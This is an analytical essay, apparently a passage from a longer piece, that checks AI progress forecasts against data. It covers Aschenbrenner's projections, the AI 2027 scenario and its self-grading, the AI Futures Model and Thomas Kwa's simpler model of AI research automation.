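The projection for chips has been accurate so far. The largest site, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and the record for computing capacity has doubled at almost exactly the rate Aschenbrenner projected. Power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a hundredfold increase would take five and a half years instead of four. Aschenbrenner assumed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, but newer chips do more computation per watt.

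The essay underestimated total investment, with a forecast of about $500 billion for 2026. By June, annual spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion. The essay overestimated revenue, with a forecast that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that rate in July, but only when their revenues are added together.

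This evidence doesn't test the last step of Aschenbrenner's argument, that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce an expert. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a student from a researcher. The deadline for the prediction about AI researchers is also a year away.

### AI 2027's accelerating curve

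In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons until models could do the work of the best human programmers. It gave some weight to a constant doubling time and some to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

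In the table, both curves start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, roughly the best any model had reached when the scenario appeared, and take 4.5 months to double for the first time.

| 80% horizon | Months, constant doubling time | Months, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 13.5 | 12 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 42 | 28 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 58 | 34 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

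There is a reasonable argument that the doubling time of AI time horizons will shrink. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon becomes infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. Skills such as planning and noticing mistakes may also transfer to longer tasks, making the step from one-year to two-year tasks easier than the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

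The accelerating curve's shape makes the horizon infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on how capable current models are. Starting from one minute instead of 15 would delay a one-year horizon by about 18 months with constant doubling times, but by only about four months with acceleration. METR's data also aren't enough to determine how strong the acceleration is.

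FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project also shared a time-horizon graph alongside the scenario, but because of an error, its curve didn't match the underlying model.

### How the scenario's authors graded it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a "pace of progress" for each quantity that the scenario had predicted for 2025. A pace of 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted. In the simplest case, the pace is the actual change divided by the predicted change over the same period. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The gain was 2.5 points instead of 13, a pace of about 0.2.

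Lifland and Kokotajlo then averaged the results within each category and combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the method. They summarized this as about 65%. The average of all 15 predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace, and they consider capabilities more informative. Their reason is sensible, but the choice of average affects the result more than the later revision to 75% did.

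OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but some other grades are harder to interpret. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, got the worst grade, 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, not because uplift had grown so slowly.

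At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to January 2027 become 32, so events set for January 2027 would happen in late 2027. The end of the takeoff would move from December 2027 to about May 2029. At 75%, the same events would fall in about August 2027 and late 2028. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this at the 65% pace, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

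The July figure of about 75% does not clearly show that progress sped up, because the fuller update gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. It also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been badly wrong.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires and how fast developers will reach that level, allowing for AI's contribution to research. A second phase simulates how AI with better research judgment could speed up progress toward superintelligence.

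Forecasts from the model have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new data from METR, both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

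Even with those changes, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median depends on the doubling time falling further, below four months. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours takes almost 11 doublings, which at four months each would take until about September 2029.

In the summer, the group added two alternatives to time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In the simplest uplift version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above 1× doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

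Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same person chose the inputs for each, and estimates of uplift come largely from employee surveys, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

METR researcher Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. Changing only the parameter that sets how much the horizon trend accelerates can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and two main equations:

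*S*′ = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*E* ÷ *CS*)^*v*)

*S* is software efficiency, and *S*′ is how fast it improves. *L* is human labor, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, so automating 90% of tasks makes labor ten times as productive. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows.

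Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing 5× a year, and that compute would grow 2.6× a year until 2029. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. Most of the assumptions are cautious, including that AI never automates everything and that superhuman research judgment gives no separate boost.

The conversion from compute to capability is again the least certain step. The next table starts from 37.5% automation and holds the growth of effective compute at 13× a year (5 × 2.6), ignoring the feedback from automation and the later slowdown in compute growth. Its rows cover Kwa's range for *v*, and the middle row uses the midpoint of 1/*v*.

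| Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4.5× | Early 2029 |
| 17× | Late 2031 |
| 67× | Mid-2034 |

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on *v* and β. Kwa called the inputs "basically educated guesses" and gave the exact date little weight. The result is similar to the AI Futures Model's, but Kwa's model is based on that model, so the two share many assumptions and could be wrong for the same reasons.

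### What an early match can confirm

The biological anchors model projected the compute of 2025's largest training run almost exactly, but correcting its other inputs moves its median date for transformative AI by about two decades. The accurate compute projection is little evidence that the model is right about how much compute transformative AI requires or how compute turns into capability.

Early data also can't distinguish between curves that separate only later. In the table of time horizons above, the constant and accelerating curves reach two hours within six weeks of each other, but they reach one working year about two years apart. After the first year, a forecaster using either curve could reasonably have said it was on track.

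The hardest part to test is the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The most dramatic predictions in *AI 2027* depend on this loop, but it had little effect in 2025, the year that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. Slowing the whole scenario to 65 or 75% of its original pace assumes that the loop will be delayed by the same proportion as revenue and benchmark scores. METR considers a backtest of Kwa's model infeasible because AI automated very little research before 2025. METR's disputed estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic is an early attempt to measure the effect directly.

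Early data could rule out the fastest forecasts from these models well before the dates they predict, for example if uplift stopped growing while effective compute kept rising. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of evidence to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that disappointing progress could increase it by spreading the probability over more years. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence available by the end of 2026 would show with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.
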